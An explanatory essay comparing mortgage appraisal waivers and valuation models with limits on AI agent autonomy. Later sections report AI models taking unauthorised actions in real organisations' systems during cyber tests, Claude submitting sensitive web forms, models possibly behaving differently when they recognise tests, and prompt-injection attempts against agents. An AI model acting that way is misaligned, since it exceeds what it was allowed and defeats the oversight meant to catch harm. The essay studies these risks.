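The summaries of the letter by ABA Banking Journal and ICBA don't explain how the groups arrived at $625,000. The increase from $400,000 is 56%, close to the growth in US house prices since the threshold was last raised in 2019, so the groups probably just adjusted it for house prices.

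Other methods give lower figures:

| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| House prices since 2019 | About $625,000 |
| Consumer prices since 2019 | About $520,000 |
| House prices since 2019, followed by a fall of a fifth | About $500,000 |

The consumer price figure uses the indexed exemption for small higher-priced mortgages, which rises about 31%, from $27,200 for 2020 to $35,500 for 2027. The last row, like the regulators' 2019 approach, allows for another crash like the previous one, when house prices fell by about a fifth.

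The break-even rule supports raising a threshold when appraisals become more expensive. In 2019 a commenter cited a median appraisal fee of $450. Fannie Mae's savings of $45 million for 76,000 households in the second quarter of 2026 come to about $590 per household. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that fees have risen by about as much as consumer prices. That would justify a threshold of about $525,000, if $400,000 was right to begin with.

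Another problem with indexing to house prices is that the threshold would rise fastest in a boom, when overvaluation is most likely to be widespread. ICBA mentions adjustments for rising prices but not for falling ones. Indexing may also be unlawful, because each increase needs its own finding of safety and the CFPB's agreement.

Like the current threshold, the proposal has no maximum LTV. A bank could lend $620,000 on a $640,000 house, an LTV of 97%, with only an evaluation by its own staff.

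Five appraisers' groups opposed the increase in a letter of September 1, the Appraisal Institute's *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (2026). They argued that regulators should study the effects of the 2019 increase before making another. They gave the bankers' figure as $650,000, which makes the proposed increase look slightly larger than it is. Their demand for evidence is reasonable, but regulators would first have to collect data on losses by loan size and type of valuation.

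The letter is less convincing about evaluations. The groups claimed that evaluations have "no official regulation or standards", although bank regulators have published guidelines for them since 1994. They objected, fairly, that bank staff with an interest in the loan often prepare evaluations. But as a fallback, they proposed letting appraisers prepare evaluations without following the appraisal profession's standards. This would help appraisers compete for the work but would not make evaluations more rigorous.

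The bankers had also asked regulators to revisit a separate limit of $1 million, above which a bank needs a certified appraiser rather than a licensed one. The appraisers wanted to keep the limit, arguing that higher house prices alone do not justify accepting less qualified appraisers.

By early December 2026, the bank regulators do not appear to have proposed any change to the $400,000 threshold.

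### New rules for models and AI tools

Lenders that use models now have to follow several sets of rules, including the federal rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) and 2026 guidance on model risk management, meaning how banks test, approve and monitor their models. ABA Banking Journal describes the guidance as risk-based, so checks should be heavier where a mistake would do more damage. The three banking groups want regulators to rewrite the 2010 appraisal guidelines to match.

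A risk-based approach makes sense, but a bank that judged the risk loan by loan would check its AVM too lightly, because an error in the model could affect every loan that relied on it.

A bank normally checks an appraisal before relying on it, and at present it needs its regulator's approval to use an automated tool as the main check. The groups also want regulators to drop this case-by-case approval for banks that validate their tools. The AVM rule doesn't cover such checks, so the bank's own controls under the model risk guidance would be the main protection against a tool that wrongly rejected appraisals.

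Fannie Mae sent lenders a letter on AI on April 8. According to Fannie Mae's *In Case You Missed It 2026* (2026), the letter provides a governance framework for AI and machine learning used by the companies that sell loans to Fannie Mae or collect payments on them. The framework covers these companies' tools, such as software that reads a borrower's bank statements, but not the software Fannie Mae uses to decide on waivers. FHFA remains responsible for checking the waiver software.

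### What the $3 billion in savings leaves out

Fannie Mae's main argument for waivers is that they have saved borrowers money, which it estimates at $3 billion since 2018. Skipping the appraisal also makes closing faster and more certain for lenders, according to National Mortgage Professional.

The Appraisal Institute objects that the total covers eight and a half years, which makes it about $353 million a year. Fannie Mae also doesn't disclose how many of the loans needed property data collection, which is charged separately, or whether it deducted that cost. Deducting it would probably lower the total only slightly, to about $2.7 billion if a fifth of the loans needed a $200 visit.

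Losses from wrong valuations could matter more. Consider a $400,000 house with a 90% loan, an FSD of 10% and selling costs of 10%. In the earlier calculation, an inspection that revealed the exact value would have saved about $14,400 per default. If 2% of borrowers default, as in an ordinary year, that is about $290 per loan, which is less than the $550 fee, so the waiver saves money. If the default rate doubles in a bad year and the model's valuations are also 10% too high on average, skipping the inspection costs about $1,560 per loan, much more than the fee.

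Recent results come mostly from ordinary years. National Mortgage Professional reports that 0.58% of Fannie Mae's home loans were seriously delinquent at the end of June 2026. The company set aside $226 million for losses on home loans in the second quarter, up from $103 million in the first, and rising house prices kept the amount from being higher. These totals don't separate loans with waivers from loans with appraisals. The Appraisal Institute wants Fannie Mae to publish its savings by year, loan purpose and LTV, but it would be more useful to publish losses that way.

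Consumer advocates worry that buyers lose a check on the price when an appraisal is waived. Earlier research suggests that appraisals lead to an extra price cut in about 2.8% of purchases. If a waiver saves each buyer $550, buyers as a group gain unless those price cuts average more than about $20,000, or 5% of the price of a $400,000 house. Most low appraisals are less than 5% below the price, so buyers probably gain on average. But a few buyers pay thousands of dollars more than they would have after an appraisal. First-time buyers, who made up 55% of Fannie Mae's purchase borrowers in the second quarter, are probably the least able to afford the higher price.

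Taxpayers may also bear some of the losses, as the appraisers noted in their letter, because the government insures bank deposits and guarantees many loans. It also rescued both Enterprises in 2008. The Appraisal Foundation raised concerns about the risk to deposit insurance in a submission to the FDIC, citing an estimate that about 90% of new mortgages may now be exempt from federal appraisal requirements. Bank regulators gave almost the same figure for 2014, but most of the exempt loans still had appraisals because the Enterprises or government insurers required them. This becomes less reassuring as the Enterprises waive more appraisals.

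### A new appraisal report and fewer appraisers

On November 2, 2026, the Enterprises began requiring appraisals to follow a new data standard, UAD 3.6. It replaces a set of fixed forms with one report that adapts to the property and records more details in machine-readable form. The change made appraisals harder to get in the short run, but it should eventually make them more useful to models.

McNamara (2026) reported in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* that the UAD 3.6 deadline was shrinking an already ageing pool of appraisers. Two lenders, AnnieMac and Lower, planned to rely more on waivers and in-house teams to avoid a repeat of the high fees and delays of 2022. Sexton (2026) reported in *Appraisal changes raise key questions for brokers, NAMB president says* that in October the president of the National Association of Mortgage Brokers discussed price gaps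 of $300 and delays of three to five days under the new standard.

A higher appraisal fee strengthens the case for waivers. In the earlier break-even example, raising the $550 fee by $300 would lift the minimum home value at which an appraisal is worth its cost from $550,000 to $850,000. More waivers mean less work for appraisers, and if some leave the profession as a result, fees rise again.

The evidence that this has happened is mixed. Freddie Mac counts the appraisers whose licence numbers appear on Enterprise appraisals each month. In 2026, the number of appraisals began to grow faster than the number of active appraisers for the first time since 2022, according to the Appraisal Institute. In the first months of the year, the average workload by state ranged from about 26 to 68 Enterprise appraisals per appraiser, so a shortage would probably be local at first. The count excludes licensed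 appraisers who are doing other work and might come back for better fees.

Even so, appraisers can leave the field faster than new ones can be trained. California's 1994 requirement of 2,000 hours of experience, for example, amounts to about a year of full-time work. If the Enterprises lowered their LTV limits in a downturn, they could change the software in weeks but might wait much longer for enough appraisers.

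### Whether the models will run out of fresh data

Each appraisal waiver means one fewer new appraisal in Fannie Mae's database. However, valuation models also learn from sale prices, and a purchase with a waiver still provides a sale price. Waivers on refinancings leave a bigger gap in the data because a refinancing involves no sale.

The drop in the number of appraisals is not very serious by itself. If 28% of loans have no appraisal, a neighbourhood average based on the remaining appraisals is only about 18% less precise. Many of the missing appraisals would also have been for refinancing, and these tend to contain more error than others.

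Which homes are missing matters more. The software waives appraisals on homes it can value easily, so the remaining appraisals increasingly involve unusual homes and borrowers with small deposits, while the appraisal data on ordinary homes gets older.

The six-year limit on old appraisals in Fannie Mae's 2018 rules slowed this. If a house gets a new Enterprise loan every five years, the first loan after an appraisal can have a waiver, but by the second the appraisal is ten years old and the rules require a new one. At most half of that house's loans could skip the appraisal. Freddie Mac's method has no such limit, since its model can value a house with no earlier appraisal on file.

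The problem would be worse if a model were trained on the values it had accepted. In the earlier refinancing example, owners who searched for the highest acceptable figure ended up with values 8% too high on average. If those values made up a quarter of the data for the next version of the model, and the rest were accurate, its estimates would be 2% too high. Owners would then start their search from these higher estimates, and after several rounds of retraining the bias would settle at about 2.7%. The Enterprises can avoid this by keeping lenders' stated values out of the data they use to train models and build price indices.

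A property data collection visit could record much of what an appraisal does about a home's condition, at a lower price, but lenders still use these visits for few loans. In February 2026, about one in five of Fannie Mae's purchase loans without an appraisal had such a visit, and about one in nine of Freddie Mac's. Appraising a small random sample of homes with waivers would test the accepted values and keep ordinary homes in the database. For Fannie Mae, a sample of one in fifty would have cost about $900,000 in the second quarter, or 2% of what Fannie Mae estimates borrowers saved.

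## Limits on the autonomy of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

The software behind an appraisal waiver can only offer the waiver or not offer it. An AI agent can take far more kinds of action, so a company that uses one has to limit which kinds it can take as well as the money at stake.

An AI agent is usually a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. A user gives it a goal. The model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next one, until it finishes or someone stops it. An agent that books a trip might search for flights, pay for a ticket and email the itinerary without asking the traveller anything between steps.

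### How companies set the limits

The table gives the main kinds of limit, using the example of an agent that orders supplies for a company.

| Limit | Example | Closest equivalent in mortgage lending |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Up to $200 an order | Dollar threshold |
| List of permitted actions | It can order from approved suppliers but cannot add one | Exclusion of some property types |
| Time-limited permission | Its access to the company's account expires every evening | Six-year limit on old appraisals |
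| Human approval | A manager approves anything the company cannot return | Full appraisal for loans outside the limits |
| Autonomy level | It plans the orders and asks only about exceptions | Choice between an appraisal, an evaluation and a waiver |

The spending cap looks most like the mortgage thresholds, but it is probably the least useful of these limits by itself, because some of the worst things an agent can do, such as deleting a database, cost nothing.

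Permissions get more complicated when one agent hands work to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes rules for these handoffs that limit how long an agent's authority lasts and which resources it can reach. For example, if the purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare prices, the second agent should not also get the power to pay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. An appraisal waiver is a similar transfer from the lender to Fannie Mae.

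Autonomy levels describe how much the user still does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and act together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
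| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails or reaches a step that needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent and switch it off |

Engineers used scales like this long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It adopts the five levels for agents that companies build themselves and recommends stricter controls at higher levels.

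An autonomy level describes how a model is used more than the model itself. The same model can work at level 1 for one user and level 4 for another, just as the same AVM can support a bank's evaluation or replace an appraisal. The labels also vary between scales. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues uses "consultant" for the AI's role at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at level 3. The survey states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues place two research systems at their top level. A rule that capped agents at "level 3" would therefore need to specify the scale.

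Governments have mostly left the choice of limits to companies. In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework for AI agents. Its recommendations include limiting risks beforehand and keeping people meaningfully accountable (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026)). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). US regulators took a similar approach to AVMs, requiring lenders to have controls but setting no minimum accuracy.

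### How delegation grows with use

Some of the best data on delegation come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it normally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file, though they could turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks automatic approval across all interactive sessions of people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The other figures in the table come from *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study. A "turn" is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.

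| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for new users | Over 40% after about 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% after about 10 sessions | About 9% for experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) | Under 25 minutes in October 2025 | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 |

The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most of the change was in a small number of long tasks.

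Experienced users gave more automatic approvals and also interrupted more. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, which would mean they supervised differently, not simply less. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that trust and habit mattered as well as ability. But the comparison by experience probably overstates how much individual users changed, because people who had a bad start, such as damaged files in the first week, may have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

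Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. A 50% chance of success does not justify leaving the work unchecked. Anthropic also has a financial interest in people giving models more freedom, because it earns more when they use its agent more.

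This growth did not require anyone to loosen a rule, and neither did the doubling of waivers on home purchases in five months of 2020. Anthropic then changed the default, announcing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier judges the agent's actions and replaces most requests for approval. Users could switch back. Vonk (2026), who had already chosen auto mode in June, pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it.

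Delegation has gone further inside Anthropic. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The company estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### Many small actions with the same mistake

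A limit on each loan does not stop a model from overvaluing every house by 10%, and a limit on each action does not stop an agent from repeating the same error. Suppose the purchasing agent places 5,000 orders a month, each below its $200 cap. If it gets 1% of them wrong in unrelated ways, and each mistake wastes $100, the company loses $5,000. If instead the main supplier changes how it lists prices and the agent overpays by $20 on every order, the company loses $100,000, even though no order exceeds the cap. A manager who checked five random orders would find the problem.

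*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The agents ran separately but started from the same false information, which a limit on what one agent could do in one run would not have corrected.

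Agents at different companies also make the same errors, because many businesses use the same few models. This lesson from mortgage lending therefore seems to apply well to agents. Limiting the total work that relies on one model and checking random samples of that work address the danger more directly than lowering the cap on each action.

### A good record under strict limits

In 2018, the FHFA inspector general judged that waivers carried little risk because use was low and eligibility rules were strict. That was reasonable at the time, but it had little bearing on a programme that would cover nearly half of the Enterprises' loans within three years.

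METR reached a similar kind of judgement about Anthropic's models in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or training that made the models safe. They did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report could confidently rule out misalignment.

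In both cases the risk was low because of a condition the companies were working to change. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted more waivers, and Anthropic is building more capable models.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without serious harm. Its true rate of serious harm is then probably below 0.03%. But if its access or ability is so limited that only one in a hundred harmful actions would do serious damage, it could be taking harmful actions in up to 3% of tasks. If wider access meant that half of those actions did serious damage, serious harm could occur in 1.5% of tasks, which is 50 times the upper limit estimated from the agent's record.

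The lesson may apply more strongly to agents than to waivers, because capability is hard to measure, whereas anyone with the loan data can count waivers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder as capabilities rise. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

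Reviewers can also repeat a judgement of low risk while the reasons for it weaken. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted a claim of low risk, partly because of experience with previous models and the limited capabilities of the models under review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, though it lists among its limitations that capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

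An agent's track record also depends on how often it had a chance to do harm. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers had deliberately turned on internet access and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the tasks differed and the institute's figure covers one model, but someone who had seen only the first would have badly underestimated the second.

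### Errors found months later

An overvalued home can take years to cause a loss. AI agents act much faster, but some of their mistakes have taken months to find.

The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search had missed some of the tests with internet access, and staff noticed the missing records while collecting files for METR. This is a good argument for outside reviews, since preparing for one can reveal a mistake before the review begins. Anthropic's August risk assessment also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. Anyone who judged the safeguard by its lack of known problems during those months would have been relying partly on ignorance.

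Anthropic could search existing records for evidence of these errors. After finding the fourth incident, it ran an automated scan of about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. A lender cannot find an overvaluation by rereading the loan file, because the file contains only the wrong value.

But a search finds only what leaves a recognisable trace, such as a break-in to a company's server. It may miss a slightly biased analysis that a manager relied on. When agents make mistakes of that kind, the problem may be closer to the one in home loans than to the break-in.

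### Testing the people who approve

Appraisers usually confirm the contract price, and people who approve an agent's actions may be just as lenient.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. The company's August figure, which Vonk repeats, was 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. That is plausible, but the percentages alone do not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

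Anthropic reported a better test, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through each session. The 1,053 paid developers who took part did not know what the study was measuring. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, only 13.6% of them refused the command, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. If the two checks made mistakes independently, using both would catch about 90.5%, only 1.5 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

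The comparison has some weaknesses. Paid testers have less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and the result supports a default that Anthropic wanted to introduce. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent evidence about deliberate attacks.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that a company would get more from its reviewers by asking them about plans.

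Expertise does not necessarily make reviewers more independent of an AI agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate a policy with an agent's help. The analysts made four analytical choices and a final recommendation, each with two defensible answers, and a coin flip decided which answer the agent favoured. On the four choices, they followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their answers.

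The analysts made no clear mistakes, since both answers were reasonable, but they added much less independent judgement than they thought. Unlike appraisers, they had no sale to protect and no lender to please, so paying reviewers differently would not necessarily solve the problem. Asking reviewers to decide before they hear from the agent might not solve it either, because the agent's preference raised by 53 percentage points the chance that analysts would abandon a position they had already taken.

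Reviewers are also short of time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents. These figures would be most useful if they included results from planted errors, because the number of approvals reveals little.

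### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Lenders have less reason to question a home's value when they are relieved of the duty to repurchase the loan, and AI agents raise a similar problem. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that people use authority carefully partly because they can suffer consequences, whereas the consequences of an AI system's actions fall on the people and organisations around it. An agent has nothing at stake comparable to an appraiser's licence, so the incentive to be careful has to come from whoever sets its limits.

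Making that company pay part of the loss helps only if its share is large enough. Suppose a human review costs $50 per task and would eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100,000 in damage to outsiders. The review prevents $100 of damage per task on average. A company that has to pay 40% of any damage will still skip the review, because it would spend $50 to save an average of $40. The review saves the company money only if it has to pay more than half of the damage.

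This assumes that the reviewer always catches the problem. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of problems, as in the planted test, the review is worth $13.60, and even a company that pays for all the damage should skip it. Liability would then give the company a reason to find a better check. Liability works less well for very large losses, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

AI companies also write many of the limits that apply to themselves, and they gain from loosening them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost it money. Bank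 regulators, by contrast, must make a written finding that a higher appraisal threshold is safe.

### An agent's error has no fixed size

The comparison with mortgages fails in some important ways. First, an AVM returns one number, and its error has a size and a direction, so a lender can estimate how often a house will be worth less than the loan. The loan also caps what the lender can lose. An agent chooses among many actions, and its errors can range from a misspelt email to a deleted customer database, so a single standard deviation can't describe them.

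The break-even rule for inspections is hard to apply when errors have no typical size, because a few extreme cases can dominate the average loss. Suppose one task in 100,000 causes $10 million of damage and the rest cause none. The average damage is $100 per task, which would justify a $50 review if the review worked. But a company that looked back over 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no damage and concluding that reviews were a waste of money.

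Limits on an agent are also harder to define than limits on an AVM. A lender can exclude manufactured homes from its AVM and be confident that it will not value one unless someone enters false data. Permission to use websites does not distinguish between reading a page and submitting a form on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world effects of these and similar cases to be minimal.

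Flexibility also has advantages. An AVM that assumes average condition cannot detect that a fire has destroyed the kitchen, whereas an agent can ask for a photograph, notice that two records disagree, or stop and call a person. A good agent will therefore avoid some mistakes that no valuation model could. But an agent may not take these steps reliably, and mortgage lenders never had to assess that kind of behaviour in a regression model.

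### Behaviour in a test and outside it

An AVM given the same data produces the same estimate for a tester as for a lender, so testers mainly have to exclude the listing price from its inputs.

An agent may detect from its instructions or surroundings that it is in a test, and behave differently. If it recognised 90% of tests and always behaved well in those, but did something harmful in 10% of the others, testers would see harmful behaviour in only 1% of tests. Outside tests, the rate could be 10%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests of good behaviour that companies report.

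The incidents of 2026 show that the opposite can also happen. The models' instructions described their targets as part of a simulation, but the targets were real. A model that would behave well in a company it knows is real may cause harm there if it believes the company is fictional. So test results can be better or worse than a model's behavior in real use, and nobody has an adjustment for this like the one for listing prices.

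Judging agents by ordinary use removes much of the artificiality, but ordinary tasks offer few opportunities for serious harm. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave given such an opportunity.

### Fast feedback and short-lived models

Many of an agent's mistakes are visible immediately. If it writes code that does not run, the user knows within seconds. A developer may therefore learn more about an agent in a week than a lender learns about a valuation in ten years. A track record can be good evidence about errors that show up this quickly. To show that an agent makes a particular visible mistake in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a company needs about 300,000 tasks without that mistake, and a popular agent can complete that many quickly.

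Companies can also tighten an agent's limits quickly. The UK institute's cyber tests included internet access as standard when the incident happened, but they no longer do. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents. In mortgage lending, a clear tightening like the Dutch one of 2021 is rare.

AI models also change quickly. A new one may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the earlier record may not apply to the tasks that matter most. A new AVM, by contrast, still values houses, usually by much the same methods, and its builders can test it on decades of past sales. The problem is worse when an AI model's errors take a long time to find. If a company replaces its model every six months and a certain kind of mistake takes seven months to find, it will discover every such mistake after it has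 replaced the model that made it.

Replacing an agent also limits some kinds of damage. A developer that fixes a flaw can update the agent for every customer within days, while an overvalued mortgage may stay on a lender's books for decades. But the update cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as publishing private data. This is a reason to treat irreversible actions separately, however good the agent's record looks.

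### The dispute over raising autonomy on a track record

Supporters of raising autonomy step by step can argue that human approval often provides little protection. If people approve 97% of requests and miss most of the dangerous ones, an automatic check that catches 89% of them protects users better. Real use also reveals problems that nobody thought to test for. A company can start with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to check, then extend the agent's freedom only where its record is good. People already manage new employees this way, and experienced Claude Code users seem to do something similar, giving the agent more freedom but stepping in more often.

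Results on deliberate attacks also look encouraging. Trajectory Labs, an outside company hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to smuggle malicious instructions to agents running three of Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, with repeated tries. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of all possible attacks, as many as 4% of other scenarios could still work. Real attackers also keep looking until they find an attack that works, rather than choosing at random, and then reuse it, much as some lenders kept resubmitting loans to get a waiver.

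Opponents can reply that an agent's good record with limited access and ability shows little about what it would do with more. The most serious failures are rare, may affect many agents at once, and may be impossible to reverse, so a company could raise the limit many times without trouble before learning that one increase was a mistake. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even over months.

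As models become more capable, the two sides would expect different trends in how often agents take seriously harmful or unauthorised actions when they have a real opportunity. That rate should stay low as agents get more access if good behaviour explains the record, but rise with access and capability if limited ability explains it. The answer may well differ between tasks. For ordinary programming, where errors show quickly and users can restore files, the evidence favours gradual increases in autonomy. For tasks where an agent could do catastrophic harm, METR's October review attributes the low risk mainly to limited capabilities, which supports the opponents, as does the UK test.

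Better evidence would have to come largely from inside AI companies. Outside evaluators can get access, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But they cannot always publish what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, mainly to keep it from competitors.
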